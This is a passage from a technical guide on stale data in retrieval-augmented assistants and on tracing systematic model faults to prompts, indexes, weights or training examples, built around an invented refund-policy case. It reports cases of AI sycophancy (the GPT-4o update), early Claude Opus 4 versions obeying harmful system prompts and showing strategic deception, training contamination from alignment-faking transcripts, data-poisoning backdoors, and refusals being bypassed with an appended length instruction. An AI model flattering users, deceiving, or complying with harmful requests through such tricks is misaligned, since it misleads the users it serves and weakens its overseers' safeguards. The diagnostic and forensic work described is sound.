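The last two rows of the table suggest that printing each chunk's date in the prompt is an easy remedy. But every statement in the test had an accurate year and came from a simple template that named its subject. A chunk from the middle of a manual may have neither a date nor a product name. Sorting by date also worked much less well for the 45 facts with three or more versions. It put the current version first only 53% of the time, because it covered just the two nearest statements. A company that has revised its refund policy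 five times would need to sort a longer list.

### Retiring facts when new ones arrive

The other remedy is to exclude the old version from searches. Yadav's MemStrata system breaks each statement into a subject, a relation and an object, such as (dishwasher returns, time limit, 60 days). When a new statement has the same subject and relation but a different object, MemStrata gives the old one an end date and links it to its replacement. It makes this decision without using similarity scores. Searches then skip every statement with an end date.

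In four small tests on changing software facts, such as a renamed function or a new timeout, MemStrata answered 95% to 100% of the questions correctly and ordinary retrieval 20% to 43%. Much of this gap arose because the model often declined to answer when it used ordinary retrieval. When it had to answer, it got 63% to 85% right and gave the old value for 15% to 40% of the questions, while MemStrata gave the old value for 0% to 3%. Yadav's claim that ordinary retrieval can't avoid this error "by construction" holds only for tests like these, which deliberately removed every sign of age from the text. In Murshed's test, plain search produced 96% correct answers when the prompt included years.

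The weak point is turning sentences into facts. Yadav reports that the program did this for about 97% of the templated statements but only about 44% of messier ones. The draft omits the results of the messier test because that test's questions were flawed. Real policies are similarly messy. For example, "30 days, or 60 for business customers" contains two time limits, and a rule that permits one value per relation would retire a correct one.

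Variations in names also cause errors. Murshed tried a method that identifies a fact by its subject's exact name. When later statements used shortened names, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the share of questions for which the current statement ranked first fell from 97% to 17%. Matching short forms approximately, both when storing statements and when reading questions, raised the share to 83%.

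A correct end date helps only if the search uses it. Graphiti, an existing memory system that Murshed tested on 150 of the facts, marked 157 of 179 outdated statements as invalid. Its default search still returned them, and ranked the current version first for 35% of the questions. When the search used Graphiti's marks, that figure rose to 83%. A team can test for this problem by retiring a chunk and then asking a question that used to retrieve it.

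### Timestamps, hashes and change feeds

The simplest way to find chunks whose source has changed is to compare the source's last-modified date with the import date. On the web, a program can ask a server to send a page only if it has changed since the last visit, but Mansoor and colleagues found that only 11.3% of servers in a live test gave the "not modified" reply that saves a download. The program therefore usually has to fetch the page and compare hashes, which also flags changes that make no difference to any answer.

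Neither check finds an old page that stays online, unedited, next to its replacement, because the old page's date and hash still match the index. To find such pages, the team can search the index for each new policy's nearest neighbours and have someone decide which of them the new policy replaces.

Timestamps can also be wrong. When a company moves its website to new software, every page may get the date of the move. If an employee re-uploads an old PDF containing the 60-day policy, it gets the newest date in the index. An attacker can do the same on purpose with a false update. When Murshed shuffled the dates in the test, sorting by date put the current statement first for only 48% of questions, down from 93%.

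Keeping whichever version arrived last avoids this problem but depends on the order of arrival. When Murshed shuffled that order, this method's score fell from 97% to 47%. In a milder test, the final version of a quarter of the facts arrived before the version it replaced, and the score was 73%. The store then held only the old version of those facts, so nothing in the prompt contradicted it. The refund team could compare the source's date, the order of arrival and any version number in the document, and ask a person to check whenever they disagree.

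With a change feed, the source sends a message when something changes, so the index doesn't have to wait for the next scheduled copy. Mao, Iyer and colleagues, in *Revisiting Cache Freshness for Emerging Real-Time Applications*, argue that fixed expiry times, the usual way of limiting the age of a copy, are impractical for applications that need very fresh data. Olston and Widom propose a schedule in which the source and the system holding the copy choose together what to refresh. A company can set up either arrangement more easily for its own policy pages than for a supplier's website.

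A feed can lose a message, or report a change when somebody saves a page without editing it. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) describes an algorithm that treats such signals as noisy when choosing which pages to visit. A team that relies on a feed should still compare the whole index with its sources from time to time, because a lost message can leave an entry stale until the next comparison.

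### Dates that a person has to supply

A validity date records when a statement applies, which may differ from when someone wrote or imported it. If the company announces on 1 June that the 30-day policy starts on 1 July, the old chunk gets an end date of 1 July and the new chunk gets the same date as its start date. The search can then switch from the old chunk to the new one at midnight, which a hash or last-modified date would not prompt because neither page has changed.

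Few policies have a planned end date. When the 60-day policy came out, nobody knew when the company would replace it, so the end date stayed blank, which looks the same as "still valid". The team can add a review date, say a year after publication, and list every chunk that has passed it. This catches forgotten pages, but a replaced policy can still look valid for up to a year. It also works only if reviewers read the page before they extend the date.

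### Testing whether deleted text is really gone

An import program that reads the files in a folder doesn't detect files that have been deleted. To find documents left in the index after deletion, the team compares the list of documents at the source with the list in the index and reviews those that appear only in the index. It shouldn't delete them all automatically. If the supplier's website is down for an hour, all its manuals will seem to be gone, and automatic deletion would remove them from the index. Waiting for several failed visits in a row before deleting anything prevents this.

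A withdrawn document may also remain online with a notice at the top. A cleaning script that keeps only the main text removes the notice, so the hash of that text stays the same after the withdrawal. The importer has to check for the notice before it cleans the page.

The team can test the whole route with a planted page. It publishes a help page about an invented product, waits until the assistant can answer a question about it, deletes the page, and measures how long the assistant keeps giving the answer. A pass shows that deletion works for pages that arrive by that route, but the test doesn't cover PDFs that another program imports. For a real document, the team also needs a forward lineage query and a text search for copies without a lineage record. Both may miss reworded copies.

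Saved answers are an easily overlooked source of stale data. Some systems cut costs by storing finished answers and reusing them for similar questions, so a customer can get the old refund period even after the team has cleaned the index. Mansoor and colleagues tested several such stores on 31,201 questions. One store reused answers to similar questions until a fixed expiry time, and a day later 14.9% of its reuses relied on a page that had changed. Estimating how fast each kind of content changes reduced this to 3.3%. Both figures count every hash change, including harmless ones. When a policy changes, the safest course is to clear all saved answers on the subject at once.

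### Vectors from an older embedding model

Each embedding model maps text into its own vector space, so comparing an old model's vector with a new model's is meaningless, even for the same sentence. The database will usually report an error if the two models produce vectors of different lengths, but if both produce, say, 768 numbers, the search runs normally and returns poor results.

The damage depends on how many chunks still have vectors from the old embedding model. If the team starts embedding questions with a new model but doesn't re-embed the index, nearly every result is arbitrary and somebody soon notices. A partial failure is harder to notice. Suppose the re-embedding job updates 188,000 of the 200,000 chunks and skips a folder of 12,000 that includes the new refund policy. If the two models' vector spaces are unrelated, the cosine similarity between a question and an old vector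 is like that between two random directions, which in 768 dimensions averages zero with a standard deviation of about 0.04. Any chunk with an up-to-date vector and some connection to refunds will score higher. The new 30-day policy is in the index with the right text and date, but searches never return it and instead return an old ticket about a 60-day refund.

To detect this, each entry needs a field for the embedding model and its exact version, and a query can count the entries for each value. In a healthy index, all entries have the same value, which matches the model and version used to embed questions. The count will miss cases where a job updated the field but not the vector, or where a provider changed its model without changing the name. Re-embedding a sample of stored chunks and comparing the results with the stored vectors catches both problems when they are widespread. When the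 team changes models, it can build a complete second index and switch the questions and the chunks to the new model together, so that no question is searched against vectors from a different model.

### Examples that teach an old policy

None of these checks applies to the model's weights. If the model learned the 60-day figure from fine-tuning examples, refreshing the index won't remove it from the weights. Those examples were correct when someone approved them, so they would pass again if reviewed against the original policy.

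If the team recorded which documents each example came from, a forward query from the old policy lists the examples to remove or rewrite. If not, the team can have a language model compare each answer with the current policy, but this is slower and will miss answers that depend on the policy without mentioning it, such as advice to "take a few weeks to decide".

Giving the model the current policy at question time may not be enough. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (Shepard, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It studies saved copies of a model's internal state after it has read some documents, which spare the model from rereading them but go stale when the documents change. With a single correction in the prompt alongside an outdated saved copy, the model used the correction for about a third of the questions that required combining two facts. With 512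 revisions in the prompt, it did so for less than a tenth. Corrections that named the question they answered worked more than nine times in ten, but false corrections in that form worked nearly as well.

These experiments stored memories outside the weights and used a small model (Llama 3.1 8B), and Shepard kept only questions that the model answered incorrectly from the old text and correctly from the new, so the rates can't be carried over to fine-tuning. They still give the refund team a reason to test whether the current policy overrides the figure the model learned, particularly on questions that need a calculation, such as the last day a customer can return a freezer.

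Training the model on the corrections alone isn't safe either. Shepard also tested updating a trained memory as new documents arrived. After thirteen updates on only the new material, the memory was no measurably better than one that had never been updated. Mixing in half of the earlier training data kept it close to a freshly trained one, using about half the resources. If fine-tuning behaves similarly, the team should combine the corrected refund answers with old examples that are still valid.

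A team can also reduce the problem of stale data by not making the model memorize figures that may change. For example, a training request can include the text of a refund policy, and the answer can take the refund period from that text. If different examples use invented policies of 14, 30 and 45 days, training rewards reading the policy, and there is no single figure to memorize.

### When the old version still matters

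Overwriting an old policy is the surest way to keep it out of an answer, but it is sometimes the wrong choice. Customers who bought under the 60-day policy still need it, and anyone investigating why the assistant misled someone in March needs the text that was in the index then. Murshed warns against overwriting when the history is itself the record, as in audits, and notes that nobody can undo a mistaken merge of two different facts.

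A language model that updates stored facts can delete ones it should keep. Murshed rebuilt ERASE, a published method in which a language model rewrites or deletes stored facts that a new statement seems to contradict. When the smaller of two models made these decisions, later searches returned no version of 13% of the facts. The model had deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement didn't mention.

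The alternative is to keep every version with its dates and select the right one at search time. For a purchase on day d, that is the policy that started on or before d and ended after d. Databases that fully support this store both when a statement was true and when the system recorded it. Suppose the 30-day refund policy took effect on 1 July but nobody entered it until 5 July. The correct refund period for a purchase on 3 July is 30 days, but an assistant answering that day could only have known about the earlier 60-day policy. MemStrata stores both kinds of date, but Yadav didn't test searches for a past date.

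Keeping every version takes more storage, and each search has to apply the date filter correctly or it will return the old policy. Where a customer has the right to have her support ticket erased, an end date isn't enough, because it only hides the text from search.

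## Locating the cause when outputs turn systematically flawed

The refund assistant's 60-day answers could come from a planted manual, an old policy page, a vendor's examples or an edit to its standing instructions. Checking every part of the system for every kind of fault could take weeks. The team can avoid most of this work by first finding which part is responsible. It compares the current system with the last version that behaved well, changing one part at a time.

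### Confirming the fault

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. One customer's screenshot therefore doesn't establish a systematic fault. A rise in complaints doesn't either, because the company may simply have sold more appliances. To test for one, the team puts a fixed set of reference questions to both the last good system and the present one, with the same settings.

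Because both systems answer the same questions, the team can concentrate on the questions where only one of them is right. Suppose that, out of 200 refund questions, the old system alone is right on 18 and the present system alone is right on 2. If neither system were better, each of these 20 questions would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least this uneven would be

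2 · (1 + 20 + 190) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0004

so chance is a poor explanation.

Smaller declines take many more questions to confirm. At the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about 2,900 questions per system for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 77%, if each system gets different questions. Giving both systems the same questions usually reduces that number.

A fixed set can't reveal a fault that none of its questions test for. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive decisions. The update had generally done well on OpenAI's usual tests, and the few users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The refund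 team should therefore add the complaints to its fixed set, each in several wordings.

### Finding where the fault concentrates

Suppose the current system gets 19 of the 200 questions wrong, or 9.5%. That overall rate obscures a serious fault in one group. The system gets 17 of the 40 questions about fridges and freezers wrong (42.5%), but only 2 of the other 160 (just over 1%).

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that was hard to detect from average accuracy. From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. Even if every one of those requests had failed, average accuracy would have fallen by only 0.8 percentage points. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go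 to the same server, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

The refund team can group its answers by product, language, date, server, index version or anything else it logged, but logging may conflict with privacy. Anthropic limits its engineers' access to users' conversations and reports that this made the faults harder to reproduce.

Dividing the answers in many ways also produces false leads. If the team tests 20 groups at the 5% level, it should expect about one to look unusual by chance, so it has to confirm a suspicious group with new questions. Confirming the group still doesn't identify the cause. Wrong answers about freezers could come from freezer manuals in the index, freezer examples in the training set, or a line about large appliances in the prompt.

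### Changing one part at a time

Before repairing the system, the team saves a copy of its prompt, software, index and weights, because the repair may otherwise destroy evidence of the cause. The team can then reduce the problem for customers before it finds the cause. After OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, it changed the system prompt the following Sunday night to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

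The refund team now asks each of the 40 fridge and freezer questions five times, which gives 200 answers per run. It tests the last good system, the current one, and combinations of their parts. The numbers are invented.

| Run | Prompt | Serving software | Index | Weights | Wrong answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last good system | Old | Old | Old | Old | 4 |
| Present system | New | New | New | New | 86 |
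| Restore the old prompt | Old | New | New | New | 84 |
| Restore the old software | New | Old | New | New | 88 |
| Restore the old index | New | New | Old | New | 85 |
| Restore the old weights | New | New | New | Old | 5 |
| Put the new weights in the old system | Old | Old | Old | New | 83 |

The fault comes from the new weights. Restoring the old weights almost eliminates it, and the new weights are enough to produce it in an otherwise old system. Restoring the old prompt, software or index changes the count by no more than two, which is well within normal variation.

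New weights can differ from old ones because the base model, the training settings or the training data changed. Suppose the base model is the same, but the team changed the settings and moved from version 3 of the training set to version 4, which added vendor batch 7 and the 8,000 generated examples. To separate the effects of these changes, the team has to retrain the model several times.

| Training data, all with the new settings | Wrong answers out of 200 |
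|---|---|
| Version 3 | 5 |
| Version 4 | 87 |
| Version 4 without vendor batch 7 | 84 |
| Version 4 without the generated examples | 6 |
| Version 4 without 8,000 random examples from other sources | 81 |

Training on version 3 with the new settings doesn't produce the fault, so the settings alone aren't responsible. Removing the 8,000 generated examples shrinks the training set by 16%, which might change the model's behaviour whatever the examples contained. The control run therefore removes 8,000 other examples at random, and this makes little difference. A backward lineage query from the generated examples then leads to the old refund policy. The runs can't identify which of the generated examples caused the fault.

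#### Reading the pattern

Restoring the old version of a component in the current system tests whether the fault depends on the new version. Putting the new version into the old system tests whether it can cause the fault by itself.

| Old part restored in the present system | New part placed in the old system | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fault disappears | Fault appears | This part is the cause |
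| Fault remains | Fault appears | Another part can also cause the fault by itself |
| Fault disappears | No fault | This part causes the fault only in combination with another change |
| Fault remains | No fault | This part is probably not involved |

If both the index and the weights contain the 60-day policy, restoring only one of them leaves the fault in place. A team that tests only by restoring old versions one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither is a cause.

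OpenAI thinks the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update may have come from combining changes that had each looked beneficial alone. It often tests small adjustments separately and then combines them in one model, and this update included changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreement. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and does not report retraining the update without one of the changes.

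Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since five parts with two versions each can form 32 systems. Testing each part in both directions takes ten runs, plus one for each of the two complete systems. If the results suggest an interaction, the team can then test pairs of parts.

If one part has changed many times, the team can use binary search to find the change that caused the fault. With 64 edits to a prompt, it tests the version halfway through, then the middle of whichever half contains the faulty edit, and finds that edit in six tests. This works only if the fault persisted in every version after it first appeared.

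The team can't swap some parts separately, such as an index and the embedding model that matches it.

A swap can also identify the change that exposed a defect rather than the one that created it. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a problem in the code that selects each token. In August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper defect in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. Restoring the old code would have stopped the bad answers, so a swap would have identified the rewrite as the cause, even though the defect was older.

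That fault was also intermittent. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4, but it reversed the change for that model as a precaution.

### Why data is not the first suspect

Restoring an old prompt takes minutes, while retraining a model can take days, so it makes sense to test the prompt first even if the training data seems the more likely cause. Published incidents also show that faults outside the data can look like a decline in the model itself.

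Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) concerns weeks of complaints about its programming tool. Anthropic found three causes, none of which involved the model's weights or training data.

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten delays | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the tool less intelligent |
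| The tool began removing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the removal on every later turn, so the model lost the record of why it had made earlier choices |
| A new system prompt instruction limited the length of the model's text | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell |

The changes affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first Anthropic could not reproduce the faults, either in its tests or in its own use of the tool. But it immediately established that the same models worked normally for developers who reached them directly through its API rather than through the tool, which made the weights an unlikely cause.

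The bug that removed old reasoning took over a week to find and confirm, partly because two unrelated experiments interfered. One was an internal experiment with message queues. The other changed how the tool displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. A comparison is reliable only if the team tests the system that customers use. Anthropic plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version.

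Anthropic examined the prompt by removing lines one at a time and running a broader set of tests. One test showed that the length limit, which had passed several weeks of internal testing, caused a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company also reports that the limit did harm in combination with other prompt changes, so removing lines individually might have missed the effect without those changes in place.

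The three faults in Anthropic's 2025 postmortem were also outside the training data. They were a routing error, a token-selection fault, and a server setting that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Searching the training set for Thai text wouldn't have explained those characters.

These six faults come from two posts by Anthropic, which chose what to investigate and publish, so they don't show how often data is to blame. Nobody outside the company has published a check of the findings. The faults do show that a team can waste a long time searching its data if it hasn't first ruled out the prompt, settings and software.

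### A habit that spread from one personality

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault that did originate in training. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when complaints about overfamiliar answers led it to investigate the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few of the creatures asked to include those words in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1 launched, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company wasn't especially alarmed. It doesn't give the starting rates, so the words could still have been rare.

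After the launch of GPT-5.4, the increase was larger, and OpenAI looked for where it was concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, and one called "Nerdy" had a system prompt that asked for playful enthusiasm. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The number of mentions per response was therefore

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

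times as high with Nerdy as without it. OpenAI reasoned that a general fashion on the internet would have spread more evenly. But a third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy prompt, so the prompt couldn't be the whole explanation.

#### The paired comparison

OpenAI suspected its reinforcement learning because mentions of goblins and gremlins seemed to increase with each release. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a task, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The investigators used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word.

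Comparing answers within a task avoids confusing the effect of mentioning goblins with other differences between tasks. Fantasy stories mention goblins more often than tax advice does, and the two might receive different scores for unrelated reasons.

The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets there were or how large the difference in scores was. The comparison also doesn't show that the creature words themselves raised the scores. Answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, which the reward was meant to encourage. Replacing only the creature word in each answer and scoring it again would separate the two explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test.

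#### How the habit left its context

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out why the creatures also appeared elsewhere, it tracked how often the model mentioned them during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For instance, if mentions doubled from 5% to 10% of Nerdy answers, they might also double from 0.1% to 0.2% of other answers. OpenAI concluded that the behavior had transferred from the Nerdy training.

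Reusing the model's answers could have strengthened this transfer. Developers often fine-tune models on answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning. If some of those answers mention goblins, the next round of training makes goblins more likely to appear, and the model then writes more examples that mention them.

OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It then added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list of suspect words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A filter that deleted every example mentioning an animal would therefore have removed good answers about frogs along with the bad metaphors. OpenAI doesn't explain how it identified the legitimate uses, but one way would be to check whether the user had asked about the animal.

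Researchers outside OpenAI have tested whether a habit learned under one prompt can spread like this. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned two small open models on four behaviours, including using the word "Goblin" in every answer. They trained a separate model under each of 15 system prompts and tested it under the others. Models trained under "You are a helpful assistant" also used the word widely under other prompts, but models trained under some of the other prompts largely used it only under the prompt they were trained with.

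To explain the difference, the researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state before fine-tuning. The further a prompt moved it, the more the behaviour stayed confined to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. Training a model on one behaviour without a system prompt also made later behaviours spread more widely, even when they were learned under a different prompt.

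These results make OpenAI's account plausible, but they also suggest that such habits don't always spread. On this theory, Nerdy's distinctive personality should have kept the habit fairly confined, so the reuse of model-written answers may have mattered more than the original reward. The goblin experiments used models with 4 and 8 billion weights and ordinary fine-tuning rather than rewards, so they can't establish what happened in OpenAI's much larger training process.

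#### Why the next model was already affected

After OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality prompt in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned the creatures less often. GPT-5.5 never had the prompt, yet it mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit must by then have been in the weights.

OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but these changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause. As a temporary measure, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

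A team that traces a fault to its training data should check training runs still in progress as well as finished models. A forward lineage query can find these runs if the training program records its input data at the start of the run rather than at the end.

OpenAI doesn't report how often a model trained entirely after the repair mentions goblins. That figure would be the strongest test of its explanation, because it would show whether removing the suspected cause stops the mentions. Outlets such as The Decoder repeated OpenAI's figures without checking them independently, and outsiders can't repeat the paired comparison without the company's training records.

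### Two data faults in Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes two faults that involved data more directly: a missing dataset of harmful system prompts and transcripts about the fictional company Jones Foods. Anthropic found both through the model's behaviour.

#### The missing dataset

Anthropic tested the model throughout fine-tuning and found that early versions would help plan terrorist attacks if a system prompt asked them to. In a more targeted test, the system prompt told the model to sell sham medical products through an advice app. Early versions almost always complied, much more often than previous Claude models had.

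Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found more strategic deception in one of the early versions than in any other frontier model it had studied, and advised against releasing that version. Anthropic believes obedience to harmful prompts explains most, but not all, of this result. The company had no results from the same tests on the final model.

Anthropic discovered the omission while investigating this obedience. After it restored the dataset and made its other changes to the fine-tuning, the model's compliance with the medical app prompt returned to the level of its predecessors. Retraining with only that dataset restored would have shown how much the omission contributed, but Anthropic doesn't report doing so.

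Comparing the list of datasets with the previous model's list could have revealed the omission in minutes, before training began. This check works only if the manifest records how many examples the training program drew from each dataset, because a file can be listed with the correct hash and still contribute nothing if someone set its share of the mixture to zero.

#### The published transcripts

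Anthropic noticed the other fault while assessing an early version of the model. The model referred to the fictional scenario mostly when asked about animal welfare or when a prompt contained the unusual tags that the earlier experiments had used to mark its private reasoning. When one prompt combined those tags with the question "How are you?", the model began by listing invented instructions to dismiss concerns about animal welfare.

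The model was repeating a fictional company's name and a distinctive format, both from Anthropic's own paper. Most investigations have less specific clues, such as a false refund period of 60 days, which could have come from thousands of shops.

Anthropic believes that the large number of transcripts and their format, which resembled the one it used in later training, both contributed to the problem. It didn't report retraining the model without the transcripts, which would have meant repeating the pretraining. Its explanation relies on the close match between the model's statements and the instructions missing from the transcripts.

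Anthropic also tested whether the transcripts had affected the model more broadly. After the repair, it compared the model's behaviour with the paper's tags and with the ordinary ones, and found it no worse with the paper's tags on several measures. It concluded that a broader influence was very unlikely, though it describes the experiments as small and exploratory.

To help developers exclude such material in future, Anthropic is adding canary strings (distinctive machine-readable markers) to the transcripts it publishes. The strings help only if developers search for them and websites that copy the transcripts keep them.

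The contamination also means Anthropic can't reliably test Claude Opus 4 with evaluations based on the earlier paper, because the model was trained on text describing the scenarios.

### When no clean baseline exists

The swap procedure needs an earlier system that worked, and sometimes there isn't one. OpenAI thinks the goblin habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. If the refund assistant has given wrong answers about freezers since its launch, restoring an old version won't fix them.

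The team can still make comparisons within the present system. OpenAI's paired comparison needed no earlier model because it compared answers the same model wrote for the same task. The refund team could compare freezer questions the system answers correctly with similar ones it gets wrong, then look for differences in the retrieved chunks. This can reveal a cause that affects some answers, but not one that affects them all equally.

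Versions of the model saved during training can also serve as baselines. If the model gives the right refund period after 1,000 training steps and the wrong one after 2,000, the team can first check the examples used between those steps. Earlier examples may also have contributed, because a fault can build up gradually and become visible only when it passes some threshold.

Running the logged prompts from the wrong answers, including the retrieved chunks, through other models can help narrow down the cause. If several unrelated models also output "60 days", the prompt or the chunks are probably the cause. If they all output "30 days", the assistant's weights may be the cause, although the other models may just be better at ignoring a bad chunk. For a fine-tuned model, the most useful comparison is usually its base model, because the two differ only by the fine-tuning.

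The team can also build a simple system from the parts it trusts most, such as the base model, the current policy pages and a short prompt. It checks this system against the written policy, then adds the other sources one at a time. If two sources interact, the results can depend on the order in which they were added, so the team should retest any suspicious source in a different order. Each fine-tuning source requires another training run, which may limit the team to testing four large sources rather than dozens of small ones.

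If the base model belongs to an outside provider, the provider may retire or replace it before the investigation starts. Answers the company saved while the assistant was in use can still show when its behaviour changed. But the company can't ask the old model new questions or run it with the new index, so it may be unable to tell whether the provider's update or its own data caused the fault.

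## Linking a behaviour to particular training examples

The refund team used retraining runs to trace the wrong answers to 8,000 generated examples but couldn't tell which of them were responsible. Without a record of the documents behind each example, the team needs data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a given model behaviour.

### The counterfactual

An example contributed to a behaviour if the model would have behaved differently without it. To measure this directly, the team would train a second model on the other 49,999 examples and compare how often each model gives the 60-day answer. Testing every example this way would take 50,000 training runs, and even those might not be enough. Training shuffles the examples at random, so two runs on identical data can differ by more than the effect of one example. Attribution methods try to estimate each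 example's effect without this retraining.

### The influence function

The best-known estimate is the influence function. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, write the influence of training example m on a behaviour φ as

dφ/dwₘ = −∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ*, zₘ)

- φ is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the probability that the model answers "60 days".
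- wₘ is how much example m counts in training. It is normally 1, and leaving the example out sets it to 0.
- θ* is the set of model weights at the end of training.
- ∇ℓ(θ*, zₘ) is the gradient of the model's error on the example zₘ. It has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the error changes with that weight.
- H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient of the total training error changes as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for the pull of all the other examples.
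- ∇φ(θ*) gives the rate at which the behaviour changes with each weight.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. If example m counts for slightly more, training shifts the weights to reduce the error on it, hence the minus sign. The other examples limit this shift, and the shift changes the behaviour. An example with a positive influence promotes the behaviour, so leaving it out should reduce φ by about that amount.

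A toy model with a single weight shows how accurate the influence estimate is. Suppose the model predicts one refund period and is trained to minimise half the squared error on its examples, so it learns their average. From three examples of 30 days and one of 60, it learns 37.5 days. The formula estimates that removing the 60-day example would lower the average by (60 − 37.5)/4, or about 5.6 days, but the true drop is 7.5. With 99 examples of 30 days and one of 60, the estimate is 0.297 days and the true drop is 0.3. The formula extrapolates from a very small change, so it works best when each example has little effect on the result.

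The influence formula is much less reliable for a language model. It assumes that training has reached a minimum of the total error, but developers usually stop earlier, and a retrained model may end up with quite different weights. The full Hessian is also too large to compute, with 49 quintillion entries for a model with 7 billion weights. Paulo and colleagues approximated it using only the small set of weights that their fine-tuning had added. They also tried leaving out the Hessian and measuring how closely the two gradients align, which worked almost as well. When they trained the same model with different random seeds, the influence scores had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so part of the ranking depends on the seed.

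### Similar text may not be the cause

Searching the training set for text that resembles the wrong answer takes less compute. The search doesn't involve the model, so it can't show what the model learned from the text it finds. A search for "60 days" might return an answer that begins "We no longer give 60 days", which states the correct policy. It would also miss answers that state the old period in other words. Similarity search can find candidate examples, but the team still has to test whether they had any effect.

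### Tracing poison in classifiers

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, developed an early traceback method for classifiers, which assign labels to images or program files. They argued that poisoned examples work as a group, so estimating the effect of each one separately is the wrong approach. Their method starts with one input that the model mislabelled:

1. For each training example, calculate how the weights in the model's last layer would have to change for the model to treat that example as unknown.
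2. Divide the examples into two clusters according to those changes.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model to forget one cluster while keeping its behaviour on the rest.
4. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong label as before, set that cluster aside as innocent.
5. Repeat with the remaining examples until no more clusters can be set aside.

In one test, the model's error measured against the attacker's label was 0.09. It fell to 0.02 after the model forgot an innocent cluster and rose to 6.91 after it forgot a poisoned one. For every attack in the main tests, at least 98.4% of the examples the method identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. Influence functions scored below 69% on both measures for a small image dataset. On a set of 1.3 million images, the influence calculation hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

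The researchers also tested whether the poisoned examples they missed contributed to the attack. In an attack on face recognition, removing the missed examples and retraining lowered the attack's success by 0.08%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen poisoned examples lowered it by 1.02%.

These results don't carry over directly to language models. The image backdoor tests poisoned 10% of the training data, compared with 0.5% in the invented vendor attack. A classifier's wrong label is also easier to define than a fault in free text.

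### Removing the suspects and retraining

Attribution scores are estimates, so the team has to check them by removing high-scoring examples and retraining. Suppose it ranks the 8,000 generated examples and treats the top 400 as suspects. It trains one model without the suspects and another without 400 generated examples chosen at random, and repeats both runs with several random seeds. It then asks every model the same refund questions, which should be different from those used for the ranking.

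If wrong answers become rare only when the suspect examples are removed, those examples were a cause, and the model trained without them is already repaired. If both removals help equally, the ranking added nothing. If neither helps, the ranking may be wrong, or the remaining examples may be enough to teach the model the 60-day figure.

#### A fault in published training data

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, ran this kind of test on OLMo 2 7B, an open model with published training data. The model usually refused harmful requests but sometimes complied if the request ended with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Nobody had planted this behaviour, which appeared after training on 378,341 preference pairs, each with an accepted and a rejected answer to the same prompt.

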